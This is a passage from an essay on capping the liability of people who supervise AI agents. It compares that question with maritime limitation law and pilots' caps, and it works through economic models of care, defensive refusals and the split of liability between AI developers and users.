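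The companies probably paid so much because they might have lost the limit at trial. Under the convention, the limit for a ship of the *Dali*'s size, over 90,000 tons, would have been roughly $55 million for property, not much more than the limit the companies sought in Baltimore. But Maryland would have had to prove intent or knowing recklessness to break it, so the state's bargaining position would have been far weaker. A cap gives the protected party much less certainty if an ordinary management failure can remove it.

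Shipowners in American waters still seek to limit their liability. On 13 November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a docked river cruise ship in New Orleans. Less than two weeks later the tanker's owners were seeking to do so, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*.

### What a sailor or a pilot can owe

Under Article 1(4) of the convention, anyone for whose acts the shipowner is responsible, mainly the master and crew, may use the shipowner's limit. A mate who causes a collision through careless steering can therefore limit her liability to the same 27.5 million SDR as the company that employs her. No mate could pay that much, so the limit alone does little to protect her.

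The mate's real protection is the fund. Once the owner or its insurer has set one up, it counts for everyone who shares the limit, and anyone who has claimed against it can't then pursue her savings or house for the same loss. But this works only if someone else puts in the money. The convention also doesn't stop her employer from claiming against her afterwards. Whether the employer can do so depends on national employment law, as it does for the payment reviewer.

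Marine pilots have something more like a personal cap. A pilot is a local expert who boards a ship, usually for a few hours, and directs it through a harbour or channel. The ship's master remains in command, but courts have traditionally expected masters to overrule a pilot only in urgent cases, such as when the pilot is drunk, because having two people give orders can itself cause an accident.

Section 22 of Britain's *Pilotage Act 1987* limits an authorised pilot's liability to £1,000 plus the charge for the pilotage. A pilot who carelessly steers a tanker into a jetty and does £5 million of damage, on a job for which the charge was £4,000, owes at most £5,000 in total, however many people have lost money. Under section 16, the ship's owner or master owes the same whether or not the ship had to take a pilot, so the jetty's owner can claim against the shipowner, up to the shipowner's own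 limit. If a harbour authority employs the pilot, its liability for property damage is generally limited to £1,000 multiplied by the number of pilots it employs.

Section 22 has no exception for a reckless pilot, although the harbour authority can lose its limit under the Article 4 test. A fixed limit that isn't adjusted for inflation also slowly becomes close to immunity. Parliament has not changed the £1,000 limit since 1987, and inflation has removed more than half of its value.

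A pilot may still lose the cap by taking on work he is not authorised to do. The United Kingdom Maritime Pilots' Association (UKMPA) sought legal advice after a pilot refused a ship because it was too large for his class of authorisation. In UKMPA's *Legal opinion*, the lawyer answered that section 22 protects only an "authorised pilot", and that somebody who pilots a ship beyond his limits is not authorised for that ship and would face unlimited damages. The lawyer added that there had never been a test case.

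Pilots in other places have similar or greater protection. Woonings, in *The Plot of the Pilot* (2010), surveys the Australian rules, and Steamship Mutual's *Pilot Liability* (2004), an insurer's guide, covers several other jurisdictions. Some details may have changed since, but the range is wide:

| Place | What happens when a pilot is negligent |
|---|---|
| Britain | The pilot owes up to £1,000 plus the pilotage charge |
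| Victoria and Western Australia, 2010 | The pilot owes up to A$200 plus the pilotage charge |
| Queensland and Tasmania, 2010 | The pilot owes nothing |
| California, 2004 | The ship's operator must indemnify the pilot or buy insurance that covers him |
| Panama Canal, 2004 | The shipowner can recover from the canal authority if an investigation establishes the pilot's fault |

Steamship Mutual considers suing an individual pilot unlikely to be worthwhile, even where the law allows it, because most pilots have limited assets and no insurance. In California, operators could insure a pilot for up to $36 million by paying $235 per ship movement. They rarely did, preferring to take on the risk of indemnifying the pilot themselves.

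The modern British cap is easier to understand alongside an older rule that Parliament voted to abolish in 1913. Under that rule, if the law obliged a ship to take a pilot and the pilot alone caused the damage, the owner and master had a complete defence, and the victim could claim only against the pilot. Woonings describes an almost endless series of cases in which owners tried to put the whole blame on the pilot. The rule in effect gave owners a financial reason to make the pilot what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

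Australia's High Court later rejected another way for shipowners to pass on the cost of an accident. In *Oceanic Crest* (1986), a ship under a negligent pilot had damaged a wharf at Dampier, in Western Australia. The shipowner wanted the harbour authority, which employed the pilot, to bear the cost. A majority of the judges left the whole loss with the shipowner, which gives owners less reason to try to escape liability by blaming the pilot.

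### The barge with nobody on board

People who control ships from land are the maritime workers most like AI overseers, and it is unclear whether they can use the convention's limit. The leading English case, *The Stema Barge II*, concerned an unmanned barge that dragged its anchor in a storm off Dover and damaged an undersea cable. The company that had chartered the barge, Stema A/S, could clearly limit its liability. A related company, Stema UK, also faced a claim. Its staff had worked the barge's machinery, monitored the weather and helped decide to keep the barge at anchor.

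The question was whether this made Stema UK an "operator" of the barge, and so entitled to the limit. The trial judge decided that it did, reasoning that when a vessel has no crew, those who make it physically operate have some management and control of it. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2021. It held that an operator must manage or control the vessel in a fuller sense, even when there is no crew, and that Stema UK had only assisted the company that did.

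Gaskell therefore thinks a firm hired only to steer ships remotely is unlikely to be an operator, since it does not handle higher functions such as hiring crew and supplying the ship. The firm might instead try to rely on Article 1(4), which covers parties for whose acts the shipowner is responsible. He doubts this would work, because the conference that drafted the convention rejected a proposal to protect everyone who provides services directly connected with a ship's navigation. A negligent contractor could therefore face unlimited liability.

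A person who controls a ship remotely probably has the same protection as a mate on board if the shipowner employs them directly, but might have none if they work for a contractor. The IMO's Legal Committee concluded in 2021 that the convention needed amending to deal with remotely controlled ships, partly because the position of remote operators was unclear. The 2026 code for autonomous ships did not settle the matter.

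A cap for AI overseers could have the same gap. If it covered only the deployer's own employees, it would exclude people at outsourcing firms, as well as freelancers, who are among those who most need protection.

### Why the limits exist

England first limited shipowners' liability after a court in the early 1730s held an owner liable for gold that the ship's captain had taken. Alarmed owners petitioned Parliament, and the Act of 1733 limited their liability for theft by the captain or crew to the value of the ship and its freight. Gaskell points out that Parliament was also responding to French law, which already limited owners' liability. Later statutes extended the protection to collisions and other accidents.

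Limiting the owner's liability made some sense when a captain might be out of reach for months. The owner could choose him carefully but could not supervise him, so greater liability would have done little to prevent the captain's misconduct. That argument is much weaker now that an owner can telephone the bridge and follow the ship on a screen. It never applied well to the captain himself, who was aboard and could take more care.

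Today's supporters rely mainly on insurance. The negotiators of the 1976 convention started from the idea that a limit should be the largest amount an owner could insure at reasonable cost. Insurers can offer cover more easily when they know the most they might have to pay, and victims gain if the insurer can then pay them promptly. David Steel, a barrister who later became England's Admiralty judge, published a defence of limitation in 1995 under the title *Ships are Different*. It took up a question that Lord Mustill, a senior English judge, had asked two years earlier, in *Ships are Different — or are They?*

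Critics can reply that other dangerous businesses buy insurance without a general limit on what they owe. Deciding what cost is reasonable is also partly a political judgement, and countries with large fleets have an interest in keeping it low. Gaskell accepts that insurers struggle to cover some very large losses, but thinks people should keep questioning their insistence that limits are vital. Lord Denning, another English judge, conceded in *The Bramley Moore* (1963) that limitation was not a matter of justice and defended it as a convenient public policy.

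The insurance argument does little to support a cap for the payment reviewer, because her firm is better placed than she is to buy the insurance and can do so whether or not she has a cap. The pilot is a stronger maritime precedent for her, since a pilot's low limit doesn't depend on what anyone could insure.

### Have shipowners become less careful?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of the convention's limits on how carefully people run ships. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. The convention came into force in 1986, so losses fell while many owners had a limit that was almost impossible to break. A large increase in carelessness is therefore unlikely, but satellite navigation, better ship design and stricter port inspections could easily have hidden a small one.

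American oil-spill law provides a rough test of what happens when liability gets tougher. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability limits for spills, made those limits easier to lose and left states free to impose unlimited liability. Tanker spills in American waters then fell sharply. But the Act also required double hulls and spill-response plans, and large tanker spills became rarer worldwide. Tougher liability may have helped, but nobody can tell how much from the spill totals.

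Small ships are a good place to check whether limits make owners careless. A ship of 2,000 tons has a property limit of only 1.51 million SDR, and Gaskell notes that a small ship may now be worth considerably more than its limit. A 2018 audit for the international funds that compensate oil spill victims covered 103 incidents in which the ship's insurer could be identified, and smaller vessels had caused 68 of them. That count does not show that their owners were careless, because the funds mostly pay when claims exceed the shipowner's own limit. Ships with low limits would therefore appear often even if their owners were as careful as everybody else.

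The limit may also matter less to a shipowner than it seems. A collision can destroy the owner's ship, which may be worth more than the limit. Insurers can raise an owner's premiums after a bad record of claims. And many owners put each ship in a separate company, so that victims can reach little except the ship. In 1914 the Norwegian collier *Storstad* sank the liner *Empress of Ireland*, with great loss of life. The *Storstad*'s owners could have limited their liability to about C$400,000. Instead they let a court sell the ship, which raised only C$175,000 against claims of more than C$3 million, and the claimants could not easily reach any other assets. A company like that already can't pay most of a large loss, so the legal limit changes its incentives very little.

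### Have pilots become less careful?

The evidence on pilots is no better. In a 2020 report on claims involving ships under pilotage, the main mutual insurers of shipping counted 1,046 incidents over 20 years, at an average cost of about $1.74 million. Pilotage accidents can therefore cost far more than a pilot could pay, but the figures cannot show whether the caps contributed to any of them, because there is no comparison with pilots who had to pay in full. Such a comparison would be difficult to make because almost every pilot has a cap, an immunity, an indemnity or too little money to be worth suing.

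Pilots do have other reasons to be careful. They are on board the ship, so a bad accident can injure or kill them. They need a licence or authorisation to work, and they may face prosecution. Under section 21 of the Pilotage Act, a British pilot who neglects his duty and endangers the ship or the life of anyone on board can go to prison for up to two years.

The *Cosco Busan* case shows how serious these other penalties can be. On 7 November 2007 an experienced pilot, John Cota, took the container ship out of Oakland in thick fog and hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. More than 50,000 gallons of fuel oil spilled into the bay. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that prescription drugs had impaired Cota's thinking. It also blamed poor communication between him and the master, and the master's ineffective oversight. California's rules had the ship's operator or the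 optional insurance cover ordinary damages claims, so Cota had little reason to fear them.

He still lost his career. The state's pilot commission suspended his licence, and he retired. He pleaded guilty to two environmental offences, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to ten months in prison. The ship's owner and operator later paid about $44 million to settle government claims. The threat of prison did not prevent this accident, and one case cannot show whether it makes other pilots more careful. But the case does show that someone almost fully protected from damages can still lose their career and be sentenced to prison.

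People who supervise from land can face prosecution too. In May 2026 federal prosecutors announced charges against two Synergy companies and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the *Dali*'s technical superintendent, who worked on shore. The US Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* alleges that the ship relied on an unsuitable pump to fuel two of its generators. The pump did not restart by itself after the first blackout, and the ship lost power again. Prosecutors accuse Nair of falsely telling investigators that he had not known about the arrangement. No court has convicted him, but if the prosecutors are right, his case resembles that of an overseer who knows about a dangerous workaround, lets it continue and conceals it after the accident.

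### How far does an AI overseer resemble a pilot?

The payment reviewer and the pilot both make decisions about other people's property, and one mistake can cost far more than either could repay. This similarity matters most to the argument for a cap. Each also works for the profit of a business that can buy insurance and remain liable after the individual has paid. A rule modelled on the pilot's would limit the reviewer's debt to a small fixed sum, while the client could still claim its whole loss from the firm. The firm would not need a limit of its own. Victims of shipping accidents are not fully compensated because the law also limits what shipowners owe, but capping a pilot's liability does not require capping the shipowner's.

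The comparison is weaker on the question of care. A pilot trains for years to earn his licence. If the law removes the threat of damages, he still has his profession, his liberty and sometimes his life to protect. The reviewer has no licence, and a fraudulent payment will not injure her. She could lose her job, but she might find another more easily than a disgraced pilot could. The threat of damages may therefore account for more of her care than of his, at least if she has savings and believes that someone might sue her. A radiologist, who also has a licence to lose, is closer to the pilot.

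The two jobs also demand different kinds of attention. A pilot gives orders throughout a short and often difficult passage, while the reviewer spends her whole day looking at proposals that are nearly all correct. The safety record of capped pilots is therefore weak evidence of whether someone in her position would stay alert. A remote supervisor who waits for an autonomous ship to signal for help would be a better comparison, but there are still few such ships and little experience of supervising them.

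An AI agent can also repeat an error much faster than a ship can. The convention applies one limit to all the claims from a "distinct occasion", and the pilot's cap works the same way. Even at sea, people disagree about what counts as one occasion. In *Strong Wise v Esso* (2010), an Australian judge developed the idea of dividing what might look like one accident into separate occasions, each with its own limit. Gaskell worries that this could undermine the limits. Suppose the payment agent accepts a fraudster's bank details and proposes 300 payments to the same account, and the reviewer releases them all in one afternoon. With a £1,000 cap, she would owe £1,000 if the payments count as one occasion, but could owe £300,000 if each counts separately.

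## What does economic theory predict when a person's losses are capped?

The safety record at sea could not show how caps affect care, because ships, ports and inspections changed at the same time. Economists instead use a model that holds everything else constant. They assume a person weighs the effort of being careful against the damages she might have to pay, and calculate how her care changes as the cap falls. Under a negligence rule, they predict that the cap can fall a long way with no effect, until at a certain point care drops suddenly.

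### The accident model

Let x be the care a person takes, measured in dollars of effort. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as she takes more care, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the dollar before. An accident does harm h. The expected cost to everybody is the cost of care plus the harm multiplied by its chance:

x + p(x)·h

The best level of care, which economists write as x*, minimizes this sum. Each extra dollar spent on care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm until care reaches x*, and less than a dollar's worth after that.

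Under strict liability without a cap, her own expected cost is the same sum, so she chooses x*. With a cap c, she minimises

x + p(x)·min(h, c)

where min(h, c) is the smaller of the harm and the cap. A cap above the harm changes nothing. Once the cap is below the harm, she still bears the whole cost of her care but saves only c when she prevents an accident. At x*, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If the cap is a tenth of the harm, that dollar saves her only ten cents, so she cuts back until the last dollar of care again saves her a dollar. In the language of calculus, she stops where −p′(x) = 1/c instead of where −p′(x) = 1/h. Her care falls steadily as the cap falls, and below some level she takes none.

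A negligence rule gives a person a stronger reason to take proper care than strict liability does, because she owes nothing if she meets the standard. If courts require her to spend x* on care and she does, she bears only that expense. If she spends a smaller amount x, she saves some effort but faces an expected payment of p(x)·min(h, c), where p(x) is the probability of harm, h is the harm and c is the cap. A cap must reduce this payment a good deal before she will give up complete safety from liability, so she still meets the standard when the cap is somewhat below the harm. At some lower cap she stops meeting it, and her care drops abruptly to the level she would choose under strict liability with the same cap.

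Economists first studied capped losses in the case of judgment-proof people, who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed why negligence works better than strict liability for such people. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved the result in a more general model that included insurance and risk aversion. In his example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that makes her liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes her liable for $30,000. In the basic model, a statutory cap on her losses has the same effect as a limit set by her wealth, so the theory also applies to liability caps.

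### The payment reviewer's thresholds

Suppose the payment reviewer can work either carefully or carelessly. If she is careless, there is a 2% chance each year that a fraud will get past her and cost a client $1,000,000. Careful review lowers the chance to 1%, which prevents $10,000 of expected loss a year, and costs her $400 a year in effort. It is therefore worthwhile for everyone taken together.

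Whether being careful is worthwhile for her depends on the cap and on which losses a careless reviewer must pay for. Under an "every-loss rule", a careless reviewer pays for any fraud that gets through, and a careful one pays for none. Carelessness then costs her an expected 2% of the cap. She is careful if that amount is at least $400, so the cap must be at least $20,000.

Courts usually also ask whether carelessness caused the loss. Half of the frauds that get past a careless reviewer would have got past a careful one too. Under a preventable-loss rule, she pays only for the other half, so carelessness costs her an expected 1% of the cap, and the cap must be at least $40,000 to keep her careful. The legal scholar Mark Grady argued in 1983 that this rule is closer to what courts do. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, showed that it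 can remove negligence's advantage over strict liability. It does so in the reviewer's case, where strict liability also requires a cap of $40,000.

Clients will sometimes fail to prove that she was careless, even when she was. If they succeed only half the time, her expected payment halves and the cap has to double:

| What a careless reviewer pays for | Smallest cap that keeps her careful if clients always prove fault | If they prove it half the time |
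|---|---|---|
| Every loss | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Only losses that care would have prevented | $40,000 | $80,000 |

Each of these figures is the cost of care divided by the amount by which care reduces her chance of having to pay.

Suppose a court could take no more than $30,000 from her, which is all she has. Unlimited liability would then deter her no more than a $30,000 cap. Under the every-loss rule, if clients always prove fault, $30,000 is enough to keep her careful. A cap of $25,000 would also be enough, but one of $10,000 would not. In the other three cases in the table, she is already careless, so no cap can reduce her care. A cap therefore makes this reviewer less careful only if it is below $20,000 and clients can nearly always prove fault. A radiologist with $500,000 in savings has more to lose, so a cap could weaken her incentive to be careful in all four cases.

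These thresholds are low because careful review takes little time in the example. At $20 an hour, $400 a year is about five minutes of extra effort each working day. If careful review took half an hour a day, it would cost her about $2,400 a year and still be well worth doing, but the caps needed to keep her careful would rise to $120,000 under the every-loss rule and $240,000 under the preventable-loss rule. Few clerks have that much money, so the threat of damages would not keep most of them careful, with or without a cap.

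The calculation also leaves out the risk of dismissal. If she would be dismissed for a careless mistake and lose $20,000 in earnings, that alone is enough to keep her careful under the every-loss rule, even if she is completely immune from damages. The threat of dismissal works less well if the firm dismisses anyone who lets a fraud through, however careful they were. Dismissal then resembles strict liability, and losing the job would have to cost her $40,000 to have the same effect.

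### When care comes in degrees

Most overseers can choose among many levels of care. Suppose that every further $400 of effort halves the chance of a fraud getting through, so that $800 lowers it to 0.5% and $1,200 to 0.25%. The best amount of effort is then $2,000 a year, and courts set the standard there. The reviewer's choices look like this, assuming she could pay up to the cap:

| Cap | Her effort under strict liability | Her effort under negligence with the every-loss rule |
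|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| $300,000 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $100,000 | $800 | $800 |
| $30,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the overseer makes the full effort the court requires unless the cap falls below $320,000, at which point her effort drops abruptly by $800. The preventable-loss rule produces the same effort as strict liability.

With a $30,000 cap she takes no care at all, although the same cap kept her careful when the standard required only $400 of effort. A court may therefore get less care by demanding a lot from someone with little to lose than by demanding a modest amount, because she gives up on meeting the higher standard. A legislature that caps overseers' liability would have to consider how much care courts require as well as the size of the cap.

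A cap also matters less if most mistakes are small. Suppose careless review also lets through several wrong $5,000 payments each year. She is still fully liable for those under a cap of $20,000 per payment, and she may well check every invoice to avoid them. If the same checks would expose the $1,000,000 fraud, clients keep most of the protection. They lose it if detecting the fraud requires a different precaution, such as calling the supplier, that catches few of the ordinary errors.

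### People who dislike risk

The calculations so far treat a 2% chance of losing $30,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $600. Most people would find it worse, especially if the $30,000 is everything they own. Textbooks often represent this by valuing wealth by its square root, so that the last $10,000 a person loses hurts much more than the first. For a reviewer with $30,000 who thinks this way, the cap needed to keep her careful under the every-loss rule falls from $20,000 to about $16,700. Under the preventable-loss rule, it falls from $40,000, which is more than she has, to about $26,700. Fear of losing everything can therefore keep a person of modest means careful when the earlier calculations imply she won't be. It isn't enough under the preventable-loss rule if clients prove fault only half the time.

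This strengthens the case against a very low cap, because liability does more to keep people careful than the simple model suggests. But liability also exposes even careful reviewers to risk if courts sometimes blame careful people. In Shavell's ideal arrangement, people who dislike risk take the best level of care and end up with the same wealth whether or not an accident happens. Liability can't achieve both if courts make that mistake.

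Dislike of risk can also change how liability rules compare. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, suggested that people may take more care under strict liability than under a preventable-loss version of negligence, because they are more likely to have to pay. This extra care is sometimes excessive. People have less reason to take excessive care under negligence, since someone who meets the standard gains nothing by exceeding it, as long as courts apply it accurately.

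### Care that costs money

The reviewer's care is effort, which doesn't reduce her savings. A freelancer might instead spend $1,000 of her savings on software that verifies bank details. If a fraud still gets through and she has to give the client everything she has left, the client receives $1,000 less than if she hadn't bought the software, so the client has in effect paid for it. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a person who may go bankrupt can therefore take too much care as well as too little.

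The effect looks small for most overseers. The freelancer gets this subsidy only if the fraud happens, so with a 2% chance of fraud it is worth about two cents for every dollar she spends on care. She also has to be short of money to get it. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) points out that spending on care reduces a person's assets but not a statutory cap on liability. A capped overseer with plenty of money therefore gets no subsidy, and in the basic model a cap can only reduce the care she takes.

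### Care that makes the loss smaller

Overseers can also limit the damage after something has gone wrong, for example by checking the day's payments at noon and stopping the agent if it has been paying a fraudster. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that a cap has a more drastic effect on this kind of care, because under strict liability a person with capped losses takes either the best level of it or none.

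Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a fraud that the reviewer cannot prevent. The fraud costs $1,000,000 if nobody looks until evening. A noon check limits the loss to $100,000 but takes effort she values at $400 a year. Under strict liability with a $100,000 cap, she owes $100,000 whether or not she checks, so she has no financial reason to do it. The check becomes worthwhile for her only when the cap reaches $120,000, because it then lowers her expected liability by $400 a year (2% of $20,000). Under negligence, a $20,000 cap is enough, because making the check frees her from liability altogether.

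If she instead owed 10% of any loss, the most she could owe would still be $100,000, but the noon check would reduce that to $10,000 and be well worth $400 a year. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan draw this distinction between caps and proportional reductions in liability. If care affects only the chance of a loss, the two work in the same way. If care affects the size of the loss, reducing it always saves money for a person who owes a share, but not for a person whose liability stays at the cap.

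This could be a serious weakness in a cap for people who oversee AI agents, because an agent can repeat a mistake many times in an hour. Suppose the reviewer realises that she has been approving fraudulent payments all morning and that her liability has already reached the cap. Stopping the agent immediately rather than later saves her no money, even under a negligence rule, if her earlier carelessness has already made her liable. She would probably stop it anyway, because she wants to keep her job and doesn't want to help a thief, but the model does not include those motives.

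A cap may also lead people to put their effort into the wrong precaution. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that when preventing accidents and limiting damage require separate measures, a person facing strict liability with a mid-sized cap may spend too much on prevention and neglect limiting the damage. An overseer in that position might examine each approval very thoroughly but never practise shutting the agent down.

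### Why insurance may not help

One response to people who cannot pay is to require them to buy liability insurance, since they have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the payment reviewer were strictly liable, a fair premium for $1,000,000 of cover would be $10,000 a year even if she was careful. With only $30,000 to lose, she would be spending 97% of that premium to cover losses she could never have paid herself.

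Compulsory insurance makes sure that clients get their money, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can do so charges careless people more, which makes them careful. If it can't, a fully insured person has nothing to lose and takes no care, so insurance is worse for safety than leaving her to risk her own savings. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) later reached the same conclusion about care. An insurer could check whether the reviewer's firm requires a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the reviewer was reading what was on her screen.

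In these models, limited liability also encourages too much of a risky activity. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant because it will never have to pay the billions that an accident could cost. The reviewer's firm decides how many payments the agent handles and how many reviewers check them, so this problem arises mainly if the cap also protects the firm. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2003) examines a similar problem, in which consumers injure others with a product and cannot pay in full, and finds that it can be best to make the manufacturer pay the rest.

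### What people do in the laboratory

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, tested the basic model on students at the University of Jena in Germany. Each participant earned 40 units of experimental money by doing sums, then made up to ten decisions about whether to spend one unit to lower the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would take all of another student's money. This was either 30 units, which the participant responsible could always repay in full, or 50, which was more than they had. Some participants owed nothing for an accident, some were strictly liable, and some were liable only if they had not spent the unit.

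The model predicted that no participants would pay for safety without liability and that all of them would with it. Participants actually paid 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Liability increased care by much less than predicted because many participants were careful even without it. Participants who described themselves as more selfish took care less often without liability, and liability seems to have worked mainly by changing their behaviour.

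Participants were about equally careful whether or not they could compensate the victim in full. The model predicts proper care in this game as long as a person has at least 20 units to lose under negligence or 25 under strict liability, and the participants always had at least 35. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that a limit above the threshold does no harm, but it did not test a limit below the threshold, where people may take too little care.

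*Efficiency of sharing liability rules* (2020) describes an experiment in which two firms jointly caused harm and could spend money to reduce it. When a firm could not pay its share of the damages, participants invested too little in safety, as the theory predicts.

Liability may also influence people in ways that don't depend on the amount. In *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019), participants in groups of four could earn 6 units safely, or earn between 14 and 22 while causing each of the other three to lose 4. In some sessions, they had to compensate the others only half the time. The harmful choice then still earned more on average in every case, so a selfish person would always have made it. Yet even this weak liability led to better choices for the group than no liability, and participants gave more weight to the group's total earnings. A low cap might likewise keep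 people more careful than the amount they could owe would on its own, by reminding them that the harm is their responsibility. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment made compensation less likely rather than limiting its amount.

### Why an overseer refuses good actions

The accident model covers only how carefully the reviewer checks. She must also decide what to do with a payment that still looks slightly odd after her check. If she approves it and is wrong, she may have to pay part of the loss, but if she is right, only the client and the supplier benefit.

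Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to release a $1,000,000 payment, and holding it when it is genuine would cost the client $10,000 in late deliveries. Releasing it is better on balance if the chance of fraud is below about 1 in 100. If courts never made mistakes, a reviewer who had made all the proper checks could safely follow that rule, because she would owe nothing for a fraud that got through. But courts judge with hindsight, so suppose they wrongly blame a careful reviewer for one in ten of the frauds she releases.

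Let q be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, w the chance that a court wrongly blames her, c the most she can lose, and k what holding the payment costs her personally in complaints and extra work. Releasing the payment costs her an expected q·w·c, so she holds it if

q·w·c > k

If holding costs her nothing, so that k is zero, she holds every payment with the slightest chance of fraud, and does so under any cap above zero. If it costs her something, she holds the payment once q exceeds k/(w·c). With w at one in ten and k at $5, the results are as follows:

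| The most she can lose | She holds a payment if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| $30,000 | 1 in 600 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 400 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 20 |

A lower cap makes the reviewer less defensive, but with a $20,000 cap she still holds many payments that she should release. With a $1,000 cap, she releases payments that are too risky. A cap reduces defensiveness most among wealthy overseers. Someone with $1,000,000 to lose would hold a payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent, and a $20,000 cap would stop her from doing so. The same cap makes only a modest difference for a reviewer with $30,000 to lose.

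Deffains and colleagues' game offers some evidence that liability can discourage useful actions. The harmful choice was worthwhile for the group when it earned 20 or 22 units, because the extra earnings exceeded the 12 units that the others lost. When participants had to pay only half the time, strict liability seemed to put some of them off even these worthwhile choices, while negligence did not. The harmful choice still earned them more on average, so money cannot explain their reluctance. They may have disliked hurting people. If overseers feel the same way, some of their defensiveness would remain under any cap.

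A $5,000 cap would lead the reviewer to release the right payments, but she needs at least $20,000 at stake to check them carefully, or slightly more if courts sometimes blame careful people, so no single cap can do both. Based on the model, one remedy is to raise what each hold costs her as well. If a hold cost her $20 instead of $5, perhaps because her manager asked her to justify it, she would hold payments only when the chance of fraud was above 1 in 100, even with $20,000 at stake.

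## Who should carry the risk when a person supervises a machine?

In the accident model, only one person decided how careful to be. When a person supervises an AI agent, the risk depends on both the developer, who decides how much to spend on making the agent accurate, and whoever checks the agent's work. Three recent economic models examine how the law should divide liability between the two. None includes a cap, but they help show whose liability affects which decision.

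### Users who trust the system too much

In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model a system that only gives advice, such as one that reads scans for a doctor. A manufacturer with no competitors chooses the system's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy it. If she does, she receives a prediction and puts in some effort of her own before making a decision that may harm someone else. She is liable for a share α of any harm, and the manufacturer is liable for the rest.

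If the supervisor judges the system's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes her pay for all the damages. She then puts in the right amount of effort because she bears the full cost of her mistakes. The manufacturer owes nothing but still invests the right amount in accuracy, because a more accurate system saves her money and she will pay more for it.

The result no longer holds if she overrates the system. Her incentive to make an effort is proportional to α(1 − q̃), where q̃ is the accuracy she believes the system has. If it is wrong once in 100 cases and she thinks it is wrong once in 1,000, she behaves as if she owed only a tenth of the harm, even when she is fully liable. A payment reviewer who underestimated her risk of missing a fraud by the same factor would need $200,000 at stake to be careful, instead of $20,000. She doesn't have $200,000, so showing her how often the agent is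 wrong would probably do more than any change in her liability.

Users' beliefs also affect how much the manufacturer spends on accuracy. It spends too much if their confidence rises faster than true accuracy, and too little if their confidence rises more slowly. Making the manufacturer pay for part of the harm can correct this, but users then have less at stake and make less effort. The change can still be worthwhile, for example if the manufacturer stops overspending on accuracy and users take more care because the system is less accurate. To set the right share, a legislature would have to know how wrong users are and how their beliefs change as systems improve. Obidzinski and Oytana accept that this will vary between systems.

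The model fits a doctor better than the payment reviewer. The user in the model gathers information the system lacks, such as whether a sick patient would benefit from treatment, while the reviewer mainly checks whether the agent is wrong.

### Users whose attention fades

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), covers systems that do most of the work alone and hand the difficult cases to a person. As a system becomes more autonomous, the person has to step in less often but does so less attentively. In their example, each intervention costs the user 40 in effort, and the two systems cost 5 and 25 to develop:

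| System | How often the user steps in | Expected harm each time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 10 | 50 |
| Less autonomous | 60% of cases | 20 | 41 |
| More autonomous | 20% of cases | 30 | 39 |

The more autonomous system is best overall, even though its users do the most harm when they step in. But a quarter of users don't realise their attention slips, so they will pay only for the effort a system saves them. If users are liable for the harm, a manufacturer that wants to sell to everybody earns more from the less autonomous system.

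Making the manufacturer liable gives it a reason to build the better system if it keeps selling to everyone. But it might instead raise the price and sell only to users who understand the risk, because they will pay more to avoid carrying it. In the example, the manufacturer then profits most by selling the less autonomous system at a higher price, which leaves a quarter of users without a system and raises the total cost to 44.5.

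The paper also considers users who all know their limits and can pay closer attention by trying harder. Their incentive to try harder is proportional to α(1 − π), where π is the share of situations the system handles alone. Greater liability makes them more attentive, but the effect weakens as the system becomes more autonomous. Under full liability, the user of a system that handles 98% of situations has only a twentieth of the incentive of someone whose system handles 60%.

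In this version, too, the best rule makes the user pay for everything. But the model assumes that people can stay alert if they try. It also assumes that harm happens only when the person steps in, whereas a payment agent does its worst damage when nobody steps in.

### Accuracy that buyers cannot see

Both models assume that buyers can observe at least roughly how good a system is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, an expert chooses between a safe option, such as an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery, and an AI system recommends one of them. She can pay to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination, meaning a confident output based on false information, but the check catches only some hallucinations. She does not know how much the developer has spent on improving accuracy.

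If the operator, here the expert, is liable, she checks when it is worthwhile and takes only sensible risks. But the developer invests nothing in improving the machine, because buyers won't pay for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the operator often checks too little because somebody else will pay for the harm. Operator liability can therefore be better only when it leads the operator to check and checking is worthwhile.

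De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a set of numbers in which the harm is five times the benefit of the risky option. Their formulas then give roughly these results:

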